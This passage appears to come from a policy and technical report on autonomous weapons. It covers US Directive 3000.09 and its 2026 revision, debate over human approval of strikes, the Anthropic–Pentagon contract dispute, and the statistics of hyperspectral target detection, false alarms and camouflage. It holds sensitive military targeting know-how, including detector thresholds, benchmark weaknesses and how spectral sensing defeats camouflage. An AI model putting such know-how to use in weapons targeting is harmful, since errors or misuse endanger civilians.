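The other requirements are more concrete. Testing must give enough confidence that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. It must also show that the weapon will complete its attacks within the commander's intended limits on time, area and other factors. If the weapon cannot do so, it must break off the attack or get further input from its operator. For example, a drone ordered to search one valley for an hour must stop if it reaches the ridge or the hour runs out, unless an operator extends its orders. Operators also need controls they can readily understand, information about what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

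Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before forces receive the weapon, the same officials must agree, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The weapon needs both approvals again if engineers later change its algorithms substantially, or if commanders want to use it against very different targets or in very different surroundings.

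Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, though not from the rest of the directive:

- semi-autonomous weapons that nobody intends to use autonomously
- weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects
- supervised weapons that protect drones and other uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

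The senior officials approve a type of weapon and its intended use, not individual strikes, and the policy does not require anyone else to approve each strike. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the armed force intends to use them. Tan points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are used semi-autonomously only because of doctrine and policy. A commander could change the order that requires human approval for those weapons, and the hardware would not prevent it.

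### The 2026 revision

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a new AI strategy, subtitled *Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance*. The strategy treats speed, integration into operations and accountable execution as decisive, according to *Sensing the Threat* (2026) by Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that on 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

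In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg saw the text and described it in an article carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the doctrine, the Pentagon says that people now initiate actions, and it expects a move to systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. That would be a shift from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The Pentagon also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not provide them.

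A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The statement and the doctrine do not necessarily conflict, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine's passage on AI comes from a chapter about the future.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. News searches up to early December found no report of a new version, though the Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it. The memorandum requires AI to be controllable, and defines this as being able to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. A weapon could meet that definition without anyone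 approving each strike.

Congress may write some of these rules into law. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June that keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic it used to choose targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version is less specific, and the Senate committee's may not become law.

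The draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that these weapons work against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. This is a serious problem for controlling the system instead of each strike, because testing has to catch many of the errors that nobody will look for later.

The armed forces are meanwhile moving quickly. On 30 September Hegseth ordered preparations for a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The Army plans to speed up delivery of autonomous "fires", weapons such as artillery and missiles, by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

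### Could machines judge better than soldiers?

Arkin argues that machines could eventually tell soldiers from civilians better than people, who make mistakes and sometimes commit atrocities under the stress of battle. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has more information, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. It also feels no anger when a comrade dies, and it can combine readings from several sensors faster than a person can. Arkin does not claim that today's machines can reliably tell soldiers from civilians, or that any machine will do it perfectly.

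Fear and revenge affect satellite analysts less, since they usually work far from the fighting. But fatigue and boredom do affect them, so part of the argument still applies.

People under pressure can also show restraint that the rules do not demand. Houston Cantwell, a retired US general, described an example in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. In 2010 he was flying an F-16 over an Afghan town when gunmen attacked the American convoy he was escorting. He believed the law and his orders allowed him to bomb the buildings they were firing from. He and his wingman held back because they feared for civilians nearby, and a gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later. Software that applied only the formal rules might have bombed the buildings. Arkin could reply that engineers can program a stricter rule, and that Cantwell was not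 under fire himself. Cantwell's account is also only one case, and officers are less likely to tell magazines about their worst decisions.

Even if machines become better judges, that alone is not a reason for people to stop approving strikes. Suppose a machine proposes 100 attacks and two of them are wrong. If an officer can only approve or refuse, approving everything leaves the number of wrong attacks at two, and careful review may reduce it. The main drawback is that the officer may refuse or delay good attacks. Delay can also harm civilians, for instance if a tank that was alone when the machine proposed the attack is beside a bus by the time the officer approves it.

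Approval could also make matters worse if commanders let the software propose weaker matches because they expect the officer to catch the errors. If the officer then approves nearly everything, more wrong attacks go ahead than the machine would have made alone with a stricter threshold. Where this doesn't happen, Arkin's argument is a better reason to let a machine veto a person's decision than to remove the person. The software company Palantir has shown a somewhat similar tool, which searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and other civilian sites and leaves the decision to a targeting officer.

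### Pierson's division of labour

Pierson wants machines to search every image first, and analysts to justify any exception where they scan manually instead. People would then interpret the machine's findings and decide how to act on them. She compares this with radiology, where the most effective systems look for tumours and fractures first and doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis. She thinks the main obstacles are institutional. Analysts are personally accountable for their judgements, and their agencies have little doctrine for handling a machine's confidence scores, so analysts fall back on checking by hand.

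Pierson's paper covers ordinary satellite photographs and aerial video, not hyperspectral images. Hyperspectral images must be searched by machine first, but that does not settle the dispute over human approval of strikes. Pierson wants faster detection but leaves the decision to people, who can decide only on what the machine has found.

She also warns that targeting needs finer labels than analysis does. An analyst counting a unit's vehicles may only need to know that an object is a tank. For a strike, the difference between a T-72 and a T-90 can matter for operational and legal reasons, and because hitting the wrong thing could escalate a conflict. Suitable training examples are hard to collect, and they go out of date as the enemy modifies its equipment.

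A commander may limit an autonomous weapon to "enemy tanks", but that limit is particularly hard to apply with spectral detection because the spectrum may not show which tanks are the enemy's. A T-72 and a T-90 from the same army may have the same paint, so their signatures could match even though the tanks differ. Even if the system identifies a T-72 correctly, the type alone doesn't show whose tank it is, since Russia and Ukraine have both used T-72s.

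To deal with outdated labels, Pierson proposes continual retraining, with officials approving future updates in advance. This is hard to reconcile with Directive 3000.09, which requires new senior approvals when an autonomous weapon's algorithms change substantially. If a detector partly retrained itself on each new image, as Gong and colleagues' design does, it would be unclear whether officials had approved the version choosing the targets.

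Voyager Technologies' product page *GEOINT Advanced Sensor Automatic Target Recognition* advertises radar target recognition with "ultra-low false alarm rates that do not require human adjudication". The page gives no test results or false-alarm rate to support this claim. "Adjudication" here probably means an analyst's check of the software's label for a target, not an officer's approval of a strike, since the product sends its results to "operators". But if nobody checks the label, the officer who approves the strike has less evidence on which to base the decision.

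### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, fell out over who decides when AI is reliable enough for weapons. The Pentagon wanted to change its contract to remove safeguards against using the models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States, but Anthropic refused. Liang writes that the Pentagon then took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company in February and March, and a legal battle followed.

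Anthropic's public position was that current AI models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. This objection is much weaker than the dignity argument because better models could remove it. Arkin also makes permission depend on performance, but he emphasises what machines may achieve rather than what they cannot yet do.

The Pentagon held that a supplier should not restrict lawful military uses of its product. In its June memorandum, the White House defends the same principle on the grounds that soldiers may depend on an AI system during a mission, so no company should be able to disable it, degrade it or block its use. The White House also tells agencies to end contracts, with some exceptions, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that this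 is widely regarded as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

The Pentagon and Anthropic may have disagreed less about present weapons than their dispute suggests, since the Pentagon maintains that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. But a safeguard in a contract, unlike a statement about current practice, would still bind the Pentagon if military leaders changed their minds. The Pentagon can fairly object that elected governments and their commanders, not a software company, answer for the conduct of a war. Anthropic's supporters can reply that a model's developers may know its faults better than the buyer does. A shared test with an agreed pass mark would help, but "reliable enough" is too vague to serve as one, and soldiers' own rate of misidentifying targets is hard to measure for comparison.

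### An enemy that does not wait

A weapon that waits for approval needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and an officer who is free to answer. If only one side drops approval, it may strike first or more often. The American doctrine from April warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems. The Congressional Research Service reports a similar argument, that the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do.

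The evidence that rivals have stopped requiring human approval of strikes is weaker. The White House memorandum asserts that competitors use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, but it gives no examples. Pierson describes China as quick to use automated monitoring at sea and along its borders, but this is evidence of fast detection, not of who approves an attack.

Evidence on how much approval delays strikes comes mostly from slow bureaucracies. David Deptula, a retired US general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners of the air war in Syria said in 2015 that approving a target could take more than 45 days. He blamed a rule that, for some targets, required complete certainty that no civilians would be harmed. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting* (Beckett, 2020), a student paper from the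 US Air Force's Air War College, draws on interviews with five officers. One said that targets passed through at least seven bodies. A strike cell eventually devised its own procedure, which led to strikes in as little as three hours. The long delays therefore resulted largely from how many people had to agree and how certain they had to be. Beckett wanted AI to speed up targeting, including with hyperspectral sensors, but thought that humans should still decide whether to use lethal fire.

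Deptula expects a war with China to involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. Approving 10,000 a day would take about seven officers on duty around the clock at one minute per target, or about 70 at ten minutes. Neither number is impossible for a large armed force, although a minute may be too short for a proper check. A hyperspectral satellite's detections also take time to process and confirm with another sensor, so a few minutes for approval may add little to the total delay. The competition argument is much stronger when jamming has cut the communications link or incoming missiles leave only seconds to react. Directive 3000.09 already exempts supervised defences against such missile attacks from senior review.

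An unnamed defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that using speed as an advantage brings a much higher risk for civilians, and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course into them. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a campaign group, also saw a tension between speed and civilian safety. She pointed to a Washington Post investigation which found that Israel used AI to keep up the pace of strikes in Gaza after exhausting its earlier list of targets. Israel says that human analysts make the final decision on targets. If the investigation is right, the case is a warning that a fast pace can endanger civilians even when people make that decision.

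The main reply to the competition argument is that dropping human approval gives one side an advantage only until the other does the same. Both then strike faster, with neither ahead, and have less time to notice a mistake before it starts or widens a war. Each would be better off if both kept approval, but each is tempted to drop it or afraid that the other will. The competition argument is therefore a good reason not to accept a restriction alone, but a weaker reason to refuse a rule that binds everyone.

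A rule binding all states would be hard to enforce, because an armed force could remove the approval step by changing its software, perhaps on the first day of a war, and outsiders might not find out. States do sometimes accept bans without inspections, as they did in the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons. But armies gave up little by agreeing to that ban, and if the competition argument is right, they would give up much more by agreeing to wait for human approval of each strike.

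## How often detection is right, and what false alarms do to a target list

A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to attack tanks in one valley for an hour relies on software to recognise the tanks. An officer who approves each strike also relies on it, because the software selects which pixels the officer looks at. In both cases, the proportion of false alerts matters. In hyperspectral detection, that proportion depends as much on how rare the targets are as on how good the detector is.

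### Twenty targets in a million pixels

Suppose a satellite with 10 m pixels images an area of 100 square kilometres. The image has one million pixels, and 20 of them contain a target. A detector with a detection probability of 0.9 finds 18 of the 20. The number of false alarms depends on its false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Targets found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 | about 1,000 | 1.8% |
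| 1 in 10,000 | 18 | about 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18 | about 10 | 64% |

The detector in the first row correctly dismisses 99.9% of the background. That sounds excellent, but about 98 of every 100 alerts are wrong. The general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{P_D\,T}{P_D\,T + P_{FA}\,B}$$

where $T$ is the number of target pixels and $B$ the number of background pixels. If the area had only two target pixels instead of 20, the precision in the last row would fall from 64% to 15%. If it had none, every alert would be false, however good the detector. Nobody can work out the precision of a search in advance without guessing how many targets are there, and that is usually what the search is meant to find out.

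The table is also optimistic, because each row assumes a better detector than the row above. An operator who raises the threshold of a single detector loses targets. With the matched filter and a normally distributed background, a detector that finds 18 of the 20 targets at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 finds about 15 at 1 in 10,000, 11 at 1 in 100,000 and 7 at one in a million. At the last setting, almost 90% of the alerts are real, but about two-thirds of the targets are missing from the list.

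False-alarm rates per pixel are hard to compare between sensors. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an image with 10 m pixels has one false alarm per square kilometre, and an image with 3 m pixels has about 11, because it has 11 times as many pixels in the same area. Counting neighbouring flagged pixels as one detection narrows the gap somewhat. False alarms per square kilometre would be more useful to someone who has to check them.

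### ROC curves and rare targets

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection probability against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to loose. The area under the curve (AUC) reduces this plot to one number, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen target pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen background pixel.

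An AUC of 0.999 means that, on average, one background pixel in a thousand scores higher than a target pixel, or 1,000 pixels in a million-pixel image. If a detector ranks exactly 1,000 background pixels above all 20 targets, its AUC is 0.999, but an analyst who starts with the highest score will work through 1,000 false alarms before reaching the first target.

False-alarm rates below 1 in 1,000 take up only the first thousandth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so a detector's performance there can change the AUC by at most 0.001. In the example, only those rates give a usable target list.

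Cañas and Kerekes (2026), in *Quantifying System-Level Performance Bottlenecks in Hyperspectral Target Detection*, use a log-weighted version instead:

$$\text{wAUC} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} P_{D,i}\,\left(\log P_{FA,i+1} - \log P_{FA,i}\right)}{\log P_{FA,N} - \log P_{FA,1}}$$

The sum covers the curve from the lowest false-alarm rate tested to the highest, with each detection probability weighted by the width of its step on a logarithmic scale. The range of false-alarm rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 therefore counts as much as the range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1.

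A detector that finds no targets until the false-alarm rate reaches 1 in 1,000, and then finds them all, has an AUC of 0.999. One that finds them all from 1 in 100,000 onwards has an AUC of 0.99999. If the test starts at a false-alarm rate of one in a million, their log-weighted scores are 0.50 and 0.83. In an example with three less artificial curves, Cañas and Kerekes found that the AUC ranged only from 0.9 to 1.0, while the log-weighted score ranged from 0.27 to 0.90.

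The log-weighted score depends on the lowest false-alarm rate it includes. If that rate is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million, the same two detectors score 0.75 and 1.00, so scores from papers that use different ranges are not comparable. Some researchers report the detection probability at one fixed false-alarm rate, which is easier to interpret but gives no information about other thresholds.

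Average precision (AP), unlike these measures, takes account of how rare the targets are. To calculate it, a researcher ranks the pixels from highest score to lowest, notes the precision each time another target pixel appears, and averages those values. The result describes the list an analyst would get from that scene, and it can change a lot in a scene with fewer targets.

### The landmine comparison

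The drone study of PFM-1 landmines shows how far AUC and average precision can differ on the same image. Lekhak and colleagues scored the detectors on three nested areas: the whole mined area (5.9 million pixels), the part with the PFM-1s (530,000 pixels), and the end of that part that they had kept out of the network's training (225,000 pixels).

| Detector | Whole mined area, AUC / AP | PFM-1 part, AUC / AP | Test end, AUC / AP |
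|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral angle mapper | 0.718 / 0.128 | 0.741 / 0.223 | 0.797 / 0.144 |
| Matched filter | 0.994 / 0.043 | 0.994 / 0.523 | 0.982 / 0.358 |
| ACE | 0.998 / 0.163 | 0.997 / 0.744 | 0.989 / 0.691 |
| Constrained energy minimisation | 0.995 / 0.226 | 0.995 / 0.585 | 0.983 / 0.589 |
| Neural network | not tested | not tested | 0.982 / 0.814 |

The spectral angle mapper is the simplest of the five. It measures the angle between a pixel's spectrum and the target signature and does not account for the background.

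The matched filter has an AUC of 0.994 in both of the larger areas, but its average precision falls from 0.523 in the smaller of the two to 0.043 in the larger. The larger one contains the same mines but about 11 times as many pixels, almost all of them background, which could explain most of the fall. The other two strong classical detectors also lost most of their average precision, 78% for ACE and 61% for constrained energy minimisation, compared with 92% for the matched filter. In the whole mined area, the matched filter is far better than the spectral angle mapper by AUC but worse by average precision.

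Many of the false alarms in the whole area came from other objects, including the markers that surveyors use to fix positions on the ground. Lekhak and colleagues found that the spectra of these false alarms did not resemble the mine's, and they could not explain why the detectors had flagged them. Such errors are awkward for an officer, who might expect a false alarm to have a spectrum like the target's.

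On the test end, the neural network had the best average precision, 0.814 against 0.691 for ACE, but ACE had the higher AUC and did better over part of the range of very low false-alarm rates. The comparison slightly favours the network because it was trained on mines in the same image, while the classical detectors used a signature measured on the ground.

The test end contains only two mines, so a detector with a true detection rate of just 22% would still find both about one time in 20. All 5.9 million pixels together cover only about 980 square metres, and the test end covers only about 37. The scores help show which measure to trust, but they provide very little evidence of how well a satellite would find tanks.

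### Small scenes and shared pixels

Most published detectors have been tested on easier scenes than the whole mined area. Shen and colleagues used four airborne images. The smallest is 30 by 30 pixels and has 10 target pixels, while the two largest are 100 by 100 pixels and have 60 and 155 target pixels. Targets make up 0.24% to 1.6% of the pixels in each image, so they are roughly 120 to 775 times as common as in the million-pixel example.

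The detector's AUCs range from 0.9969 to 0.9999, which is impressive for a detection method. But if it performed equally well on a million pixels, an average of between 100 and 3,100 background pixels would rank above a target, so the ranking would make a poor target list.

A small scene also has too few pixels to measure a low false-alarm rate. In a 900-pixel image, a single false alarm is a rate of about 1 in 890. A detector with no false alarms there might have a rate of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and by the rule of thumb from Manolakis and colleagues, telling these apart takes about a million background pixels. The 900 pixels are less than 1% of the original 325-by-337 image. Researchers commonly reuse the same crops to compare their results with earlier papers, so their tests leave out the roofs and car parks in the rest of the image, which could cause false alarms.

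Anomaly detectors are tested in similar ways. *Decoupled Complementary Spectral-Spatial Learning for Background Representation Enhancement in Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes AUC as the field's most widely used measure. Its smaller test scenes are 100 by 100 or 150 by 150 pixels. Its main benchmark, HAD100, is better because it has 100 test scenes and a separate set of target-free images that a detector can use to learn the background. But the paper's main result is still an AUC averaged over the scenes. Radar researchers have the same difficulty. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), the classic radar datasets may be too limited in size, variety and imaging conditions to reflect real use, though newer ones are larger and more varied.

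Another flaw is that training and test pixels often come from one image, so they have the same sunlight, haze and soil, and sometimes the same vehicle. Neighbouring pixels also share light directly, because a pixel can collect light from well beyond its own borders. Kerekes, Ludgate and colleagues, in *SHARE 2012*, describe an experiment in which an airborne sensor with pixels of about 1 m imaged a fabric panel about 5 m across, three-quarters of it yellow felt. The estimated proportion of felt averaged 33% across all the pixels that touched the panel. It rose to 56% without the outermost ring of pixels and to 76% without the outer two rings, close to the true figure.

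Some of the light from each patch of ground spills into neighboring pixels. If a researcher randomly splits a vehicle's pixels between training and testing, the test pixels therefore contain some of the light that the network trained on. The spill also weakens the signal from small targets, which matters more for satellites. A vehicle that covers a quarter of a pixel may supply less than a quarter of that pixel's light, because some of the vehicle's light lands in neighboring pixels.

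Satellite images can be split by place so that no area appears in both the training and the test set. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (2025) did this for methane leaks, using images from two hyperspectral satellites with 30 m pixels, PRISMA and EnMAP. A methane plume is a very different target from a tank, but the same kind of split could be used for military targets. Even this dataset does not reproduce the rarity of real targets, since 41% of the PRISMA locations and 43% of the EnMAP locations contain a plume.

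The methane paper also points out that both satellites photograph only places somebody has requested, so they miss many leaks. Detection probabilities don't include these misses. A detector could find 90% of the tanks in its images and still miss every tank in the next valley because nobody pointed the satellite there.

### Blind tests

Kerekes and Snyder (2010), in *Unresolved target detection blind test project overview*, warn that analysts who know where the targets are may tune their algorithms to find them and report optimistic results. Analysts may do this without meaning to mislead anyone, and the remedy is to keep the target locations secret from them.

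The Rochester Institute of Technology, with some funding from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, built a public test on this principle. *Development of a Web-Based Application to Evaluate Target Finding Algorithms* (Snyder, Kerekes and colleagues, 2008) describes it. In July 2006, an aircraft photographed the small town of Cooke City, Montana, with a hyperspectral sensor that had 3 m pixels. The targets were civilian vehicles and small fabric panels. Anyone who registers can download two images. The first is for practice and comes with the positions of its seven targets. The second has six targets, including three vehicles from the first image in new places, and the organisers keep their positions secret.

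The user gives every pixel in the second image a score for each target and uploads the results. The website counts how many other pixels scored at least as high as the one where the target really was. This count makes the difference between a good and a poor detector clear. In a sample result for a panel in the practice image, the count was two. Addabbo and colleagues give the scene's size as 280 by 800 pixels, covering about 2 square kilometres, so that is about one false alarm per square kilometre. A detector with an AUC of 0.999 for a single target in the same scene would have about 224 false alarms.

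The test is still easier than a real search in some respects. The user knows that each target is present exactly once. The website in effect sets the detection threshold afterwards, at the level that just catches the target, while a military operator has to choose it beforehand. The two images also come from the same sensor and field campaign. Because the website returns scores quickly, a user could probably tune a detector through repeated submissions.

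One copy of each target is also too few to measure a detection probability, because the only possible results are 0% and 100%. For the SHARE experiment, Kerekes and colleagues therefore put out 48 green wooden blocks on grass and 48 yellow ones on the asphalt basketball court next to it. Each block filled between 5% and 20% of a 1 m pixel. If a detector found 43 of 48, its true detection probability would probably be between 78% and 95%, which is a wide range even with 48 targets of one kind in one place. The detection results were not ready when they wrote the paper.

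Detectors can do worse than expected in blind tests. DRDC Atlantic (2013), a Canadian defence laboratory, entered one of its recognition programs in a test with about 11,000 sonar images of the seabed. It had answers for 654 training images but none for the test images. The program found only 39% of the mine-like objects. The result is old and comes from a very different sensor, but it is useful because the laboratory published a failure. Developers don't have to do that, so published results are probably better than the average detector's performance.

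### Haze, small targets and cluttered ground

Testing a detector in every combination of weather, ground and target would take years of flying, so Cañas and Kerekes used a computer model instead. The model takes the average spectrum of each material and the way that spectrum varies, then calculates how the air, the sensor and processing change both, without creating images. It then applies a matched filter to produce a ROC curve.

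The simulated airborne sensor flew at an altitude of 10 km and measured light from 0.4 to 1 micrometre. The targets were pieces of felt and wood in grey, green, blue and red, and the scenes were forest, city, farmland and desert. A first round of about 27,000 scenarios compared seven influences on detection. The angle of the sun and the viewing angle made almost no difference, probably because the model corrects for the atmosphere. Haze, the fill fraction, the contrast between target and background, and how often the background produces extreme scores mattered most.

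A second round, of 28,000 scenarios, looked for the point at which detection starts to fall steeply. For each curve of log-weighted AUC, an algorithm drew a straight line between the two ends and found the point on the curve farthest from it, called the knee. Cañas and Kerekes then ranked the knees by how far performance fell beyond them and how sharply the curve bent:

| Influence | Where the most important knees lie | Peak importance score | Where they found no knee |
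|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility through haze | 2–6 km | about 0.7 | above 14 km |
| Fill fraction | 15–35% | about 0.55 | at 85% |
| Background extremes (degrees of freedom) | 3–5 | about 0.3 | 9 and above |

Shaw and Burke describe humid urban air with 5 km of visibility, which is within the worst range for haze. Smoke and dust, both common on battlefields, would have a similar effect.

The last row needs some explanation. The model describes the background's scores with a t-distribution, a bell curve with more extreme values than the normal distribution. The fewer its degrees of freedom, the more extreme values it has. Suppose an operator will accept one false alarm per 10,000 pixels. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the threshold would be 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. It rises to about 7.5 with five degrees of freedom and about 12.8 with three.

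Grey felt in a forest was one of the hardest targets. Its distance from the background in the whitened space was about 25, so a piece that fills a quarter of a pixel raises the score by about 6.2 standard deviations. At that false-alarm rate, the matched filter would find about 99% of such pieces against a normal background but miss most of them against one with five degrees of freedom or fewer. The two cases differ only in the rare odd pixels in the background.

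Some of these results should carry over to satellites. Most haze lies below 10 km, so a satellite looks through only slightly more of it than the modelled aircraft does. Fill fractions also mean the same thing at any pixel size. A tank can fill at most 24.5% of a 10 m pixel, which is in the middle of the range where the model's performance drops. In a 30 m pixel it fills less than 3%, which is below any fraction Cañas and Kerekes tested.

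The exact thresholds probably do not carry over. Many hyperspectral satellites measure out to 2.5 micrometres, and haze scatters those longer wavelengths less, so they might perform better in haze than the modelled sensor. But the second round assumed a sensor with no calibration error, while a satellite receives less light and is imperfectly calibrated. The model also used one summer atmosphere for every scenario and included no military paint. Cañas and Kerekes caution that their thresholds may not apply to other sensors and environments. A knee marks only where performance starts to fall faster, and performance just above it may already be too poor for targeting.

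### New places, seasons and sensors

A detector can perform well in one area and badly in another. In tests by Gong and colleagues, constrained energy minimisation had an AUC of 0.9999 in one scene and 0.53 in another, barely better than guessing. ACE was steadier, ranging from 0.94 to 0.999. The network that Gong and colleagues designed scored at least 0.989 in all four scenes, although it was trained mainly on a different image. That is encouraging, but part of the network was also retrained on each new scene. Gong and colleagues say that target signatures are usually scarce and scenes usually change in this kind of search.

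A small change in the background can cause many more false alarms. Suppose engineers use June images of farmland to set the threshold for one false alarm in 100,000 pixels. In October the fields are a patchwork of stubble, mud and new crops, and the standard deviation of the background scores is 20% higher than in June. If the scores are normally distributed, the false-alarm rate rises to about 1 in 5,300. In the million-pixel image, false alarms increase from 10 to about 190 and precision falls from 64% to 9%, even if the detector still finds all 18 targets.

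Classical detectors have some protection against this because they normally estimate the background from each new image. A neural network trained on June backgrounds keeps relying on them until someone retrains it. New materials are a problem for both kinds of detector. A detector tested over forest may never have been tried on a scene with a blue tarpaulin or a solar panel.

The same material produces different measurements on different sensors. PRISMA's bands are about 11 to 13 nanometres wide and EnMAP's about 6.5, according to the methane paper, so a narrow dip in a paint's spectrum appears shallower in PRISMA data. An engineer can recalculate a library signature for the new bands fairly easily. A network is harder to adapt because it may have learned the old sensor's noise and calibration quirks along with the paint's spectrum. It also may not accept input with a different number of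 bands.

### Field figures from ordinary imagery

The best-known accuracy figures for military software in use come from ordinary images and are several years old. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the Maven system was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Engineers have presumably retrained Maven's models many times since then, so these figures are not a reliable guide to its current accuracy.

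Soldiers misidentified about one tank in six, which is a reason not to treat human judgement as the correct answer when testing software. The percentages of tanks correctly identified cannot be used to calculate precision, because they do not count the lorries and sheds that the software marked as tanks.

In an earlier Air Force test, an experimental program for finding missiles failed when it was given images from a new sensor, Defense One reported in December 2021. Its developers had trained it on images from a sensor that saw a single missile at a slant, while the new sensor looked almost straight down at several missiles. The program was right about 25% of the time, but its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%.

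The gap between 25% and 90% is more worrying than the low accuracy. Recognition software often attaches a confidence score to each object it marks. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90% of the alerts marked "90%" are real. But engineers can check this only on images whose contents they already know, and the scores may be far off in other conditions. An officer who sees "90%" next to an alert can't tell from the number whether the software was trained or tested on similar scenes.

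### From alerts to a target list

Nobody has to strike a raw spectral alert. A second sensor can take a closer look first, and this improves the list considerably. Suppose the second look keeps 90% of the real targets and 5% of the false alarms. In the million-pixel example, the results are as follows:

| False-alarm rate of the first detector | Places to look at | Real targets left | False alarms left | Precision |
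|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,018 | 16 | 50 | 24% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 118 | 16 | 5 | 76% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 28 | 16 | 0.5 | 97% |

The 5% is an assumption, and it may be too low for the false alarms that matter most. A second sensor easily rules out a patch of odd soil, but a green lorry or tractor can look like a military vehicle in both images. The delay between the images can also cause real targets to be missed. If a tank drives off before the second image is taken, that image will show an empty field and the original detection will look like a false alarm.

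In practice, the threshold may depend on how many drones or satellites are available for the second look. Suppose a headquarters can check 50 places a day and has the detector from the start of this example, which finds 18 of the 20 targets at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. To limit the list to 50 alerts, its staff would have to lower that rate to about 1 in 27,000. The list would then contain about 13 real targets and 37 false alarms. The other seven targets would be missing, and even an officer who reviewed the list carefully would have no reason to suspect they exist.

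Both sides of the approval dispute can use these numbers. Supporters of approval can point out that a weapon attacking every alert would usually hit the wrong thing, even at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. Supporters of system control can answer that no sensible commander would let a weapon attack every alert. A commander would require a second sensor on the weapon, a strict threshold and an area with few civilians, and would accept that some tanks escape. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on knowing the false-alarm rate where the weapon will be used. Most published tests are too small and too easy to establish that rate.

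False alarms also all count equally toward precision, even though a missile that hits a tin roof may kill a family and one that hits bare soil is only wasted. Spectral detectors are likely to flag metal roofs, so a commander who wants to limit harm to civilians would need to know what the false alarms are, as well as how many there are.

A good second look with a different sensor removes the easy errors, so the false alarms still on the list are mostly objects that looked like a tank in both sensors' images. If the officer who approves strikes has only those two images, these are also the errors he or she is least likely to catch.

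## Camouflage, decoys and attacks on the classifier

In most published detection tests, nobody had tried to hide the targets. An enemy will try, and the strongest claim for hyperspectral sensing is that the usual ways of hiding no longer work. *Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025), a primer on the technology, says it reveals concealed or disguised targets that colour and thermal cameras miss. The claim has sound physics behind it for camouflage nets, because a net that looks like foliage may reflect infrared light quite differently from leaves. It is weaker for inflatable tanks, because a real tank is painted and the sensor never records the steel that would distinguish it from a plastic decoy.

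### Leaves in the infrared

Chlorophyll, the green pigment in leaves, absorbs most red light. A healthy leaf reflects perhaps 5% of the light at 670 nanometres, near the limit of what people can see. At longer wavelengths chlorophyll absorbs very little, and the air gaps inside the leaf scatter much of the light back, so the same leaf may reflect 45% at 800 nanometres. Botanists call this steep rise the "red edge". Ordinary green paint can match a leaf's colour without a similar rise at the same wavelengths.

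Farther into the infrared, water in the leaf absorbs light near 970, 1,200, 1,450 and 1,940 nanometres, which produces dips in the spectrum that dry paint and plastic lack. Water vapour in the air absorbs at slightly shorter wavelengths and hides much of the two deepest dips, so satellite measurements have to rely on their edges.

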